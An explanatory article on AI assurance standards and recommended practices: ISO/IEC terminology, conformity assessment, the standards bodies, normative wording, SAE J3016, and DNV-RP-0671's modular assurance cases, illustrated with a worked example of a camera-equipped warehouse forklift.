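# Standards and recommended practices for AI assurance, and how they relate to one another

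## What is AI assurance, and which documents guide it?

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated expectations. Those people may be the system's engineers, prospective buyers, regulators or the public. Much of this work follows standards, which a recognised body agrees and publishes for common use, or recommended practices, which set out a method the issuer advises. Dozens of these documents now deal with AI. They are used to assess quite different things, so meeting one may be little evidence that a company meets another.

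The central definition of assurance comes from an older discipline, systems and software engineering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish a vocabulary for it under the number 15026-1. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, assurance is always about a claim, so the statement "we have assured the system" is incomplete unless it says what the claim was. Assurance also requires grounds for confidence, and a buyer who feels confident because a demonstration went well may have very few.

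People generally want such grounds before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds they want. This is especially true of systems that are complex, new or built on technology with a history of problems. The standard gives software as an example of such technology.

### Claim, argument and evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE require a claim to be a true-or-false statement that puts limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated time and under stated conditions, so "the forklift is safe" is too loose to count as a claim.

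Suppose a company makes a warehouse forklift that uses a camera and a machine-learning model (software that has learned from example images) to detect people in its path. The company might claim with 95 per cent confidence that, on the indoor routes of a specific warehouse and until the model is next retrained, the camera misses fewer than one in a thousand of the standing people who come within ten metres.

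The evidence is the data behind the claim, which can come from tests, inspections, simulations or audits. Here the company stages 3,000 encounters and the camera misses nobody. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. If the true miss rate were one in a thousand or worse, the chance of 3,000 encounters in a row without a miss would be at most 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent. The clean record therefore supports the claim if three conditions hold, and most of the difficulty is in meeting them: the encounters were independent of one another, they resembled those on a working day, and the forklift runs the same version of the model that was tested.

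With only 300 encounters, all without a miss, the best estimate of the miss rate would still be zero, but the company could rule out only rates above about one in a hundred. Extra effort can therefore be worthwhile even when it leaves the estimate unchanged, because it reduces the uncertainty.

The vocabulary also distinguishes valid arguments, in which true premises would guarantee the conclusion, from sound ones, which are valid and have true premises. If low winter sun through the loading door dazzles the camera, and nobody staged an encounter in that light, the arithmetic above is still correct but one of its premises is false. ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, from tangible evidence, in a given context. Taken literally, this definition is very hard to meet, because nobody can be certain that every premise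 of a real case is true. It seems more sensible to read it as the aim of an assurance case than as a test of whether a document counts as one.

Confidence in a system can also be misplaced because the specification doesn't match what people need or because the finished system doesn't meet the specification. The forklift's claim, for example, covers only standing people, so the forklift could meet its specification and still hit a worker who kneels to pick up a box.

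Testing the AI also differs from testing the system that contains it, a distinction Hafver (2025) makes in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a talk for the risk-management company DNV. The camera may detect the worker in time, but the brakes may still respond too late. DNV therefore calls the object of assurance an AI-enabled system, meaning the whole system, including people and equipment, in which at least one component uses AI.

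The 15026-1 vocabulary leaves methods for measuring particular properties to other documents, and its scope excludes services that are operated and managed on an ongoing basis. This exclusion is awkward for AI because many AI products are such services, and Hafver lists frequent change, for example through retraining, among the main difficulties of assuring them.

### Who assesses, and what the result is called

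Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether specified requirements are fulfilled. The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts these activities by who performs them. Trials run by a forklift's maker are first-party assessment. Trials run by a warehouse owner before buying the forklift are second-party assessment, because the owner has a user's interest in the result. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the result.

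A consultant from another firm still does first-party work if the maker hires and controls the consultant. In the vocabulary, regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users' interests.

Each of these positions has drawbacks. The maker knows the system best but also gains the most from a good result. The customer cares about its own use of the system but may have no access to the model or its training data. An outside body often depends on what its client chooses to show it. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), and a body can be independent without being impartial.

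Other terms describe what assessors do. Testing means following a procedure to determine a characteristic, such as how many people the camera misses in staged encounters. Inspection means examining something to determine whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, based on the inspector's professional judgement, to general ones. For example, an engineer might inspect the mounted camera to decide whether its position is acceptable. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Auditors often examine a way of working, for instance whether the maker reviews every change to the model before release, but they can also examine a product.

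In certification, a third party reviews the results of an assessment, decides that they show the requirements are fulfilled, and issues a statement saying so. The same kind of statement from the maker is called a declaration, and the vocabulary has no term for one from a customer. These statements do not in themselves provide a legal guarantee. The certifier periodically repeats part of the assessment to keep the certification valid, and can suspend or withdraw it.

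Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The first accreditations for AI are recent. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, granted BSI, the British standards and certification company, its first accreditation for certifying organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. (A management system is the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation pursues its objectives.) BSI (2025) announced this in November 2025 and said it also holds accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body. Under this arrangement, BSI certifies its clients' management systems, and UKAS recognises that BSI is competent to do so.

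Each link in that chain has its own standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, arranges them on five levels:

- Level 5 holds the requirements for whatever is under assessment, such as a product or a company's management system.
- Level 4 holds rules for assessors in one particular field. ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify AI management systems, belongs here.
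- Level 3 holds the general rules for assessors, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems of any kind.
- Level 2 concerns the activities, such as testing or certification, for which an assessor has to prove its competence.
- Level 1 holds the rules for the accreditation bodies themselves, in ISO/IEC 17011.

### Why one pass does not imply another

AI assurance documents differ in what they assess. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, groups AI standards on this basis. Management-system standards address an organisation, assessment standards address an individual system, and audit standards address the people who certify. Another group specifies technical details such as data formats. The report also lists practice guides for engineers, such as IEEE 7000, which covers ethical concerns in system design.

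A certificate for the forklift maker's management system would show that an auditor found suitable roles, risk reviews and procedures for improvement. The maker could have all of these and still ship a detector that overlooks kneeling workers. A small firm could also build an excellent detector without a management system that an auditor would accept. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction between the standard, which concentrates on organisations' practices, and the European Union's AI Act, which concentrates on the development and deployment of individual systems.

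Two documents can both be about organisations without being interchangeable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the most heavily regulated class that it permits, to have a quality management system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with that requirement, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

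Experience with medical software suggests that assurance should examine the organisation as well as test the product. CEN-CENELEC report that, under the EU's earlier directives on medical devices, the bodies that approved devices expected software makers to run a full quality assurance system, because they reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively. The newer regulations no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has taken another route. Tests cover only a sample of a system's behaviour, and an audit of the process gives some reason to trust the behaviour they miss.

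Accreditation is even further removed from the AI. UKAS assessed BSI's competence as a certifier, which is not evidence about any client's model. Certificates are also limited in scope, so one that covers a single division of a company does not apply to the rest of it.

International standards for certifying AI systems are less developed than those for certifying the organisations that make them. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42007, the corresponding framework for schemes that assess AI systems, is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2026) circulated the draft in August, and its German edition was open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

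### The issuing bodies

The largest single source of AI standards is the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. SC 42 dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its members are national standards bodies, and it advises other ISO and IEC committees that cover products containing AI.

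The European counterpart is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. It drafts the standards that are meant to support the AI Act, and it can also adopt international ones. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, gives these counts for July 2026:

| Committee | Published | Under development |
|---|---|---|
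| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 44 | 48 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | 18 | 35 |

The counts include technical reports, which survey a subject and set no requirements. Adding the two rows may also count the same text twice, because JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts. Still, both committees have more documents in preparation than they have published, so a list of AI standards goes out of date quickly.

Volunteers, who need not be IEEE members, write IEEE's standards, and IEEE states that it does not independently verify the accuracy of the information in those standards. SAE International is a US-based engineering association that covers road vehicles and aircraft. It works on AI in aircraft with EUROCAE, a European organisation for civil aviation equipment. ISO lists both IEEE and EUROCAE among the organisations with access to SC 42's documents. UL, a US organisation that began by testing the safety of electrical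 products, now publishes a standard for autonomous products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issues voluntary guidance on AI risk.

DNV is a company with roughly 15,000 employees and is more than 160 years old. It classifies ships, certifies management systems and advises energy firms. It also publishes recommended practices.

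Documents from these bodies become legally binding only through a statute, a regulator or a contract. The table lists thirteen of the documents by what they assess. Its information on the international and European drafts is based on ISO's catalogue of SC 42's work as of June 2026 and Portail Qualité's July data sheet.

| Document | Issuer | What it assesses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
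| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 | ISO, IEC and IEEE | Nothing directly; it defines the terms of assurance | Second edition, December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | An organisation's AI management system | Published 2023 |
| EN 18286 | CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | A provider's quality management system under the AI Act | Published 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | An organisation's handling of AI risk | Version 1.0 published 2023 |
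| ISO/IEC 5338 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | The processes of an AI system's life cycle | Published |
| IEEE 7000 | IEEE | A design process, for its treatment of ethical concerns | Published 2021 |
| prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | The management of an AI system's risks | Draft in July |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | The impact of a particular AI system | Published 2025 |
| DNV-RP-0671 | DNV | A particular AI-enabled system | Published |
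| UL 4600 | UL | The safety case for an autonomous product | Published; first edition 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | AI in functional safety, where a protection system has to work correctly | Committee draft in June |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Schemes for assessing AI systems | Draft; German comment period closed in November |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Published 2025 |

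## How does a recommended practice differ from a binding standard?

A company has to follow a standard or recommended practice only if something outside the document obliges it to, however strongly the document's provisions are worded. For example, it can choose to adopt a standard full of strict requirements, and a customer can insist that it follow a practice that the issuer only recommends.

### Shall, should, may and can

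In Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives*, their rules for drafting documents, ISO/IEC (2021) give each kind of provision its own verb. In a document about the forklift from the previous section, the verbs would work like this:

- "The maker shall record every person the camera misses" is a requirement. A maker that keeps no such record cannot claim to conform with the document.
- "The maker should stage some encounters at dusk" is a recommendation. The drafters think this course particularly suitable, but a maker can choose another and still conform.
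- "The maker may use recorded video for some encounters" is a permission.
- "Low sun can dazzle the camera" states a possibility and asks nothing of anyone.

ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or the conditions in a particular country, although in everyday English it sounds at least as strong as "shall". Their example is that buildings in Japan must be earthquake-resistant because the country is seismically active.

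ISO and IEC define a requirement as something that allows no deviation "if conformance with the document is to be claimed". That condition applies to every "shall" in their standards, so a company that never claims conformance doesn't break a promise by ignoring one.

Drafters can use "shall" only for requirements that can be objectively verified, so ISO/IEC rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "The model shall be sufficiently accurate" would fail for the same reason. The drafters would have to give a measure and a limit, or require a step that an outsider can check, such as keeping a test record.

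A document's normative text sets out its scope and provisions, including both requirements and recommendations. Anyone claiming conformity has to meet the requirements. Informative text only explains. An annex can be normative or informative, so readers need to check which it is.

IEEE also grades whole documents by strength. Its standards association, IEEE SA, defines a standard as a document with mandatory requirements, a recommended practice as one that presents the procedures and positions IEEE prefers, and a guide as one that suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending any of them. Editorial slides from IEEE SA pair these three types with "shall", "should" and "may". The pairing is not strict, since recommended practices "normally" use "should", according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

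Other issuers use "shall" freely in recommended practices. IADC Lexicon's *Shall*, an entry in the drilling contractors' glossary, quotes two American Petroleum Institute recommended practices that define the word as a minimum requirement for conformity. IADC Lexicon's *Should* records that the institute's practice for offshore cranes uses "should" where a user might reasonably depart from the advice, either because a safe and comparable alternative exists or because the advice may be impractical or unnecessary.

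DNV's recommended practices for digital technology also mix recommendations with requirements. The document catalogue GlobalSpec describes DNV-RP-0665, on machine learning, as giving both, and describes DNV's practice on digital twins (computer models of physical equipment) in similar terms. Users of DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), or DNV-RP-0671, develop requirements for the case at hand and then show that they comply with them. A company does not have to use any of these practices, but if it claims to conform with one, it has to meet the requirements, just as it would with a standard.

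### What a document's type reveals

ISO has no document type called a recommended practice. It counts codes of practice and guidelines among the forms an International Standard can take, so a full International Standard can consist largely of advice.

ISO's document types differ mainly in how much agreement they need and whether they may contain requirements. The table follows Part 1 of the Directives, as revised by ISO/IEC (2026). In the table, "members" means the national bodies that participate actively in the relevant committee.

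| Type | May it contain requirements? | Vote needed | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | None fixed |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of the members voting | None fixed |
| Publicly available specification | Yes | Simple majority of the members voting | Six years |
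| Technical report | No | Simple majority of the members voting | None fixed |

Committees use a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when they cannot agree on a full standard. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, on AI in functional safety, is an example. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need, and ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years.

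A supplier's claim to conform to a technical report is meaningless, because the report contains no requirements. A technical specification can have requirements as strict as those of an International Standard, but there is less agreement behind it. ISO and IEC permit competing specifications on the same subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard, so two suppliers could each conform to a specification on that subject but meet different requirements.

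DNV ranks its documents differently. For its subsea work, it publishes service specifications for the procedures of services such as certification, and standards for technical provisions and acceptance criteria. Its recommended practices describe proven technology and sound engineering, and give guidance on using these "higher level" documents. Such a ranking can determine which document prevails in a conflict. For example, according to GlobalSpec's summary of a DNV guideline on measuring the thickness of ships' plating, the rules for classifying ships override the guideline wherever the two differ. The ranking doesn't determine whether a particular shipowner has to follow either document.

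### Where an obligation comes from

Most standards are voluntary until something outside them makes them compulsory. ISO and IEC state this in their drafting rules and also forbid drafters to write legal or contractual requirements into a standard. However, not everything called a standard is voluntary. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China released a mandatory national standard on the safety of these systems in August 2026.

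Legislation is the most direct source of obligation. If a statute requires every forklift to meet a named standard, a breach of the standard is a breach of the law. Legislators can instead state an aim in the law and treat the standard as one way of reaching it. Regulators often do something similar when they accept a document as a means of compliance, which is one method of satisfying a rule. This is common in aviation, where an applicant can usually propose another method but must persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

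A licence can make a recommended practice binding on a single company. For example, a regulator might allow an operator to run driverless forklifts at a port on condition that it follows a named recommended practice. The operator could then lose its licence for ignoring the practice, even if no general law mentions it.

Private arrangements can be just as demanding. A buyer can make following a document a term of the contract. An insurer can make it a condition of cover, so a company that ignored the document may have no insurance for the loss after an accident. Joining a certification scheme is usually voluntary, but a company that stops meeting the scheme's requirements can lose its certificate and any customers who insist on one.

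A ship classification society such as DNV publishes technical rules, surveys vessels against them and grants or withholds "class", which insurers and national authorities commonly expect a ship to have. If the rules call for a recommended practice, an owner who wants class has to follow it. The owner's obligations can also grow after the ship is delivered. IADC Lexicon's *The Society*, which draws on the 2015 rules for offshore drilling units, describes a "retroactive requirement" as one that takes effect for certain vessels already in operation, either on a set date or at an upcoming survey.

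A court's view of reasonable care is the hardest source of obligation to predict. After an accident, a judge may ask what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a published practice is evidence of what the industry knew. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards, warn that judges and contractual partners could conclude that a company knew of content in a standard and had to observe it, even if the drafters did not make it mandatory. They therefore advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving the point out if it isn't.

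The weight a court gives to a recommended practice varies with the country and the case. Following one is rarely enough on its own to defeat a claim, although some statutes make following a recognised framework a defence.

### One sentence in three settings

The sentence "performance shall be estimated on data not used in training" guards against the common mistake of judging a model by pictures it has learned from, since it may do badly on new ones. Suppose the forklift's maker reports that its camera missed three people in 3,000 test pictures, or one in a thousand, but 2,000 of those pictures came from the training data and all three misses were among the other 1,000. Estimated as the sentence requires, the miss rate is three in a thousand.

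If the sentence is in a recommended practice that the maker adopted voluntarily, the maker can't truthfully claim to conform with the practice, but nobody can fine it or make it repeat the test based on the practice alone. But if the maker has already told customers that it conforms, that statement is false, and the law on misrepresentation or misleading advertising may apply. If the sentence had said "should", the maker could have tested in this way and still claimed to conform, though its figure would have been no more accurate.

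If the warehouse owner's purchase contract requires the maker to comply with the same practice, the faulty test is a breach of contract, even though the issuer called the document a recommended practice. Depending on the terms and the governing law, the owner may be able to demand a new test, withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract.

Normally only the parties can enforce such a clause, so it doesn't help another warehouse that bought the same forklift without one. A promise to "take account of" a practice is weaker than a promise to comply with it, and a contract can also turn every "should" into a duty. It is also sensible to name an edition. When one ISO or IEC document refers to another with a date, only that edition applies, and an undated reference means the latest. If a contract doesn't specify an edition, the parties may dispute which one applies after the next revision.

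In the last case, the sentence is part of a harmonised standard, a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support EU law. Suppose the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard and the camera counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act. Using the standard is still voluntary, and failing to meet the sentence is not in itself an offence. But the maker loses the presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The maker must then show in some other way that the camera satisfies the Act. If it can't, it has breached the Act, and authorities can demand corrections, take the product off the market or impose fines.

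A recommended practice can bind a company more tightly than a harmonised standard. The warehouse owner can insist on this exact test because the maker promised it, whereas the Act lets the maker show compliance by another method.

### SAE J3016: definitions that entered regulation

A document can have legal effects even if it contains no requirements. J3016, a recommended practice from SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, although at Level 3 a person has to be ready to take over. SAE describes the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), as informative, with no requirements for driving systems, and calls its use "entirely voluntary".

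The levels depend on the roles that the designers intended for the driver and the system, not on how well either performs, so a higher level is not evidence of a safer car. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

The status of J3016 has varied with time and publisher. It first appeared in 2014 as an "information report", according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*, and SAE now lists it as a recommended practice. SAE and ISO prepared the 2021 edition together, and ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The SAE and ISO texts are the same apart from the number, the name and minor editorial details. The German standards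 body DIN lists the planned successor as a technical specification. ISO has to convert or withdraw the current version by the end of 2027 under its six-year limit.

One of SAE's stated purposes for J3016 was to help legislators and regulators settle questions of scope, and they have used it this way. The US Department of Transportation adopted J3016's levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which led the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking to call J3016 "the de facto global standard". That policy was guidance, but California went further in its 2018 regulations on testing autonomous vehicles, which defined the vehicles they covered by reference to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of J3016. A company whose test car fell within those levels needed a permit. The regulations imposed this duty, and SAE's definitions helped determine which companies it applied to.

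### Flexible guidance or binding requirements?

The simplest argument for guidance is that it can be published faster than a full standard. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association, explains that under the 2026 Directives an ISO or IEC project has up to 36 months to reach the approval stage. A full standard must also pass a 12-week vote on the enquiry draft and, if the committee then makes technical changes, normally a six-week vote on the final text. A publicly available specification needs only one eight-week ballot, and a company that publishes its own practices needs no vote of national bodies.

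DNV published DNV-RP-0671 in September 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. It presented its new AI practices as a practical interpretation of the coming law that companies could use as a basis for meeting it. Many companies probably found this more useful than waiting, particularly as some of the European standards were still drafts in July 2026. But DNV could not know the final text of the Act. It also sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in companies using its methods.

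Guidance is also easier to correct when a technology changes. SAE's own tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation. California's regulations show how difficult it is to keep law current. They cited the September 2016 edition, which SAE replaced in June 2018, about two months after the regulations took effect.

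The first argument for binding requirements is that they make results comparable. Suppose the sentence about training data used "should", and two forklift makers have equally good cameras. One tests on new pictures and reports three misses in a thousand. The other mixes in its training pictures and reports one in a thousand. Both can say they followed the practice, but the more careful maker looks worse. A buyer who compares the two figures would choose the wrong supplier, or at least choose for the wrong reason.

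Enforcement matters because voluntary guidance is likely to attract companies that were already inclined to be careful. The companies that most need to change can decline it, so only an outside obligation reaches them. If good testing is expensive, declining also gives them a cost advantage over companies that follow the guidance.

Binding requirements can leave room for a technology to change. ISO/IEC tell drafters to specify performance instead of design wherever possible. In their example, a standard for tables should set stability and strength tests rather than require four wooden legs. They acknowledge that testing performance can be long, complicated and costly.

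For AI, the more serious obstacle is that a good test may not exist. ISO/IEC don't allow a standard to specify a product's reliability if no known method can verify it in a reasonably short time. Drafters can instead leave the property out, recommend a method, or require something easier to check, such as a written plan. Requiring a plan would produce more plans, but it might not make the system more reliable.

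It therefore seems better to choose between "shall" and "should" for each provision than for a whole document. "Shall" suits testing on unseen data because such testing is usually affordable, an auditor can check it, and there are few good reasons to skip it. A fixed number of staged encounters at dusk would be too many for some warehouses and too few for others, so "should" suits that provision better.

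Whether to make the document compulsory is a separate decision, and it can come later. Regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026 (China Daily, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026), more than twelve years after SAE first issued J3016. The delay gave engineers time to agree on terms and learn what to regulate, but driverless taxis were carrying passengers for several of those years.

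## What does DNV's recommended practice ask of an AI project?

The 73-page DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, describes a process that each project uses to derive requirements for its own AI system and to justify confidence that the system meets them.

DNV's research department developed the recommended practice. In *How to trust systems with AI inside*, a World Economic Forum article, Pedersen (2023), who directed the research programme, called it a response to the coming AI Act and to customers who needed reasons to trust systems containing AI. Pedersen wrote that one aim was to let companies demonstrate conformity with the Act, although the method isn't specific to any jurisdiction. The practice gives no legal advice on compliance, according to *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, an abridgement of it in the trade magazine Operations Engineer.

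The September 2023 edition appears to be the current one. The GlobalSpec catalogue still marked it "most current" in June 2026, and DNV's download page listed no successor in August.

Any organisation that develops, sells, operates, depends on or is affected by an AI-enabled system can use the practice. It does not cover the assurance of organisations, including their management systems and work processes, so the forklift maker from the earlier sections could follow all of it without showing that the company is well run. This leaves a gap, because an assurance case that needs updating after every retraining depends on people remembering to update it.

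The practice has six principles:

- Stakeholder focus means finding out whom the system affects and what matters to them.
- Evidence-based argumentation means setting out what is known about the system as claims, with reasons and evidence.
- A systems approach looks for behaviour that arises only when the AI, the equipment, the people and the surroundings interact.
- A risk-based approach directs effort to the places where ignorance could do the most harm.
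- Modularity divides the work into parts that different teams or companies can assure separately.
- A life-cycle perspective keeps the work going after the system enters service.

### From a description to evidence

*AssuranceOps*, DNV's account of applying the practice to software that changes often, divides the process into four steps. The team defines the basis for assurance, plans the activities, substantiates the claims and evaluates the remaining risk. It repeats these steps when something changes.

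The basis starts with a description of the system and its context. The practice treats an AI component as a unit of software with its own function, built from models, data and algorithms and run on particular hardware. The team must also describe the component's agency, which covers how people use it, what authority it has over them and other components, and how far it acts without supervision. For example, a camera that sounds a horn has less agency than one that applies the brakes.

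Operations Engineer explains that giving an AI component more agency can make the whole system safer if the component does a task better or faster than a person. For example, if a driver takes a second longer than the software to react, sounding a horn to warn the driver may be more dangerous than letting the software act.

The next step is to identify the stakeholders and their interests. In the warehouse, the stakeholders include the driver, the owner, the people who walk the aisles and perhaps a visiting electrician who has never seen the forklift. Their interests can conflict, and Hafver gives the example of accuracy against privacy. Storing all the forklift's video would help the maker find people the camera missed, but it would also keep a record of the staff's whole day. The assurance process is supposed to give the parties a basis for agreeing on a compromise, such as keeping only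 the seconds around a near miss. It can't guarantee that they will agree, or that the staff will have much say.

The team turns these interests into requirements and then into claims. A worker's interest in not being run over while picking up a box becomes a requirement to detect kneeling people, and then a claim with a distance, a miss rate and stated conditions. Pedersen distinguishes validating a claim from verifying it. Stakeholders validate the claim by judging whether it is the right one to make, and verification then uses the evidence to check whether it is true. Only validation could have revealed that the forklift's original claim left out kneeling people.

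DNV illustrates the argument with a ship in fog. The main claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. Two narrower claims support it: the vision model handles reduced visibility, and the autonomous navigation system remains robust in those conditions. Both could be true of a ship travelling too fast to stop within the distance the model can see, so the argument also needs a reason why the two claims are enough. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) ask for such a justification at every step. Without one, they argue, the validity of the conclusion is undefined.

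Evidence can come from tests, simulations, risk analyses or monitoring in service. The risk-based principle helps the team decide what to collect next. After 3,000 encounters with standing people and no failures, another hundred would add very little. The team would probably learn much more from a hundred encounters with kneeling people, even if the results were worse.

The practice also gives guidance on probabilistic models, which show how uncertainty about components affects claims about the system. It covers the strength of the knowledge behind these models too. Two teams might both estimate a miss rate of one in a thousand, one from trials in the actual warehouse and the other from a simulation whose lighting nobody has checked. The first estimate deserves more confidence. If a team has too little confidence for the harm at stake, it has to gather more evidence or change the system.

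### Modules and the contracts between them

Several companies usually build an AI-enabled system, and perhaps none of them knows enough to assure all of it. The practice lets each company assure its own part. Hafver calls the result an assurance module, and describes assurance contracts that keep the modules consistent. These contracts are technical specifications, although the companies could also write them into a purchase agreement.

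McGeorge and Glomsrud, both researchers at DNV, explain how such contracts can work. Their scheme is a research proposal that appeared after the recommended practice. It borrows from contract-based design, a method computer scientists developed to manage complexity. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is a finite set of assumptions about everything outside the component and *G* is a guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever all the assumptions in *A* hold, so the supplier promises nothing if an assumption fails.

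Suppose three companies share responsibility for the forklift, with invented figures:

| Company and module | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor supplier: camera | Light of at least 50 lux | At least 25 usable pictures a second |
| Model developer: detection model | At least 20 usable pictures a second | Detection of a standing person within half a second of their coming within ten metres |
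| Operator: forklift in the warehouse | Light of at least 150 lux, a dry floor and detection as above | The forklift stops before it reaches the person |

The sensor supplier has to show that 50 lux is enough for 25 usable pictures a second, but doesn't need to know how the pictures will be used. The operator argues from stopping distance. At the warehouse's limit of four metres a second, the forklift travels two metres in the half second before detection and another six while braking, so it stops with two metres to spare.

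Someone must then check that the modules fit together. The warehouse's 150 lux satisfies the camera's assumption of at least 50, the camera's 25 pictures a second satisfy the model's assumption of at least 20, and the model's guarantee matches the operator's assumption about detection. McGeorge and Glomsrud call these links refinements and give each its own module, so the forklift needs six modules, three for the components and three for the links.

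This arrangement limits the work that follows a change. If the supplier switches to a camera that delivers 22 pictures a second, it has to assure the new camera, and somebody has to recheck the link to the model. The developer doesn't have to reassess its own module, because 22 is still above the required 20. At 18 pictures a second the link would fail, even if the camera and the model each satisfied their own contracts.

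A change outside the AI can also invalidate the argument. If the operator raises the speed limit to five metres a second but leaves the camera and model unchanged, the forklift travels 2.5 metres before detection. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it needs another 9.4 metres to stop, or 11.9 in total. It would hit a person standing ten metres away.

The camera's contract leaves out a necessary assumption, because it sets a minimum level of light but no maximum. Low winter sun easily exceeds the 50 lux minimum and can still dazzle the camera, so the supplier's guarantee is false in that light, and the other two companies have no reason to suspect it. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that contract-based design gives no insight into how a system behaves. Subject experts have to judge whether the contracts are complete.

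*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) proposes using simulations to explore and test the specifications in the contracts. This could expose the missing limit on glare, but only if someone thinks to simulate a low sun.

The guarantees in the table are also absolute, but real components sometimes fail. If each of the three components fails in at most one encounter in a thousand, the chance that at least one fails in a given encounter is at most three in a thousand, whether or not the failures are independent. That bound is three times the rate any of the companies would quote for its own component, which is easy to forget when each component looks good by itself.

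Following DNV-RP-0671 takes effort. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) aim to extend its modular approach to risk and make it easier to apply. They report from industrial experience that assurance cases for complex systems easily become too rigorous and too hard to maintain. They want specialists to be able to write the argument for their own module without learning the theory that connects it to the others.

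### The companion practices

An assurance case doesn't have to argue every technical point from scratch. Where specialists already have an established method, McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend that the case justify the choice of method, cite it and use its results as evidence. DNV's other recommended practices for digital technology can supply some of these methods. On the forklift project, the team might use them as follows:

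| Practice | Subject | Possible use for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0665 | Machine-learning applications | Assuring the detection model throughout its life |
| DNV-RP-0497 | Data quality management | Checking how the developer manages its training pictures and incident records |
| DNV-RP-A204 | Digital twins, from concept to operation | Assuring a computer model of the warehouse, for encounters too dangerous to stage |
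| DNV-RP-0317 | Sensor systems | Assessing the camera against its technical requirements |

GlobalSpec's catalogue shows that documents in this family cite one another and that DNV-RP-0671 draws on them. The machine-learning practice is the most closely related to DNV-RP-0671. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes it as a set of assurance activities and requirements meant to keep machine-learning applications fit for purpose and within acceptable risk. It focuses on the application itself, while DNV-RP-0671 addresses how the application affects the rest of the system.

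Each result is only as reliable as the results it depends on. If the digital twin simulates a dry floor but the warehouse floor is often wet, the twin will make the forklift's brakes look better than they are, and careful work on the detection model won't correct that. The overall argument therefore has to include reasons why the twin resembles the warehouse closely enough for this purpose, even if the twin has passed its own assessment.

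### Why DNV doubts the five-year certificate

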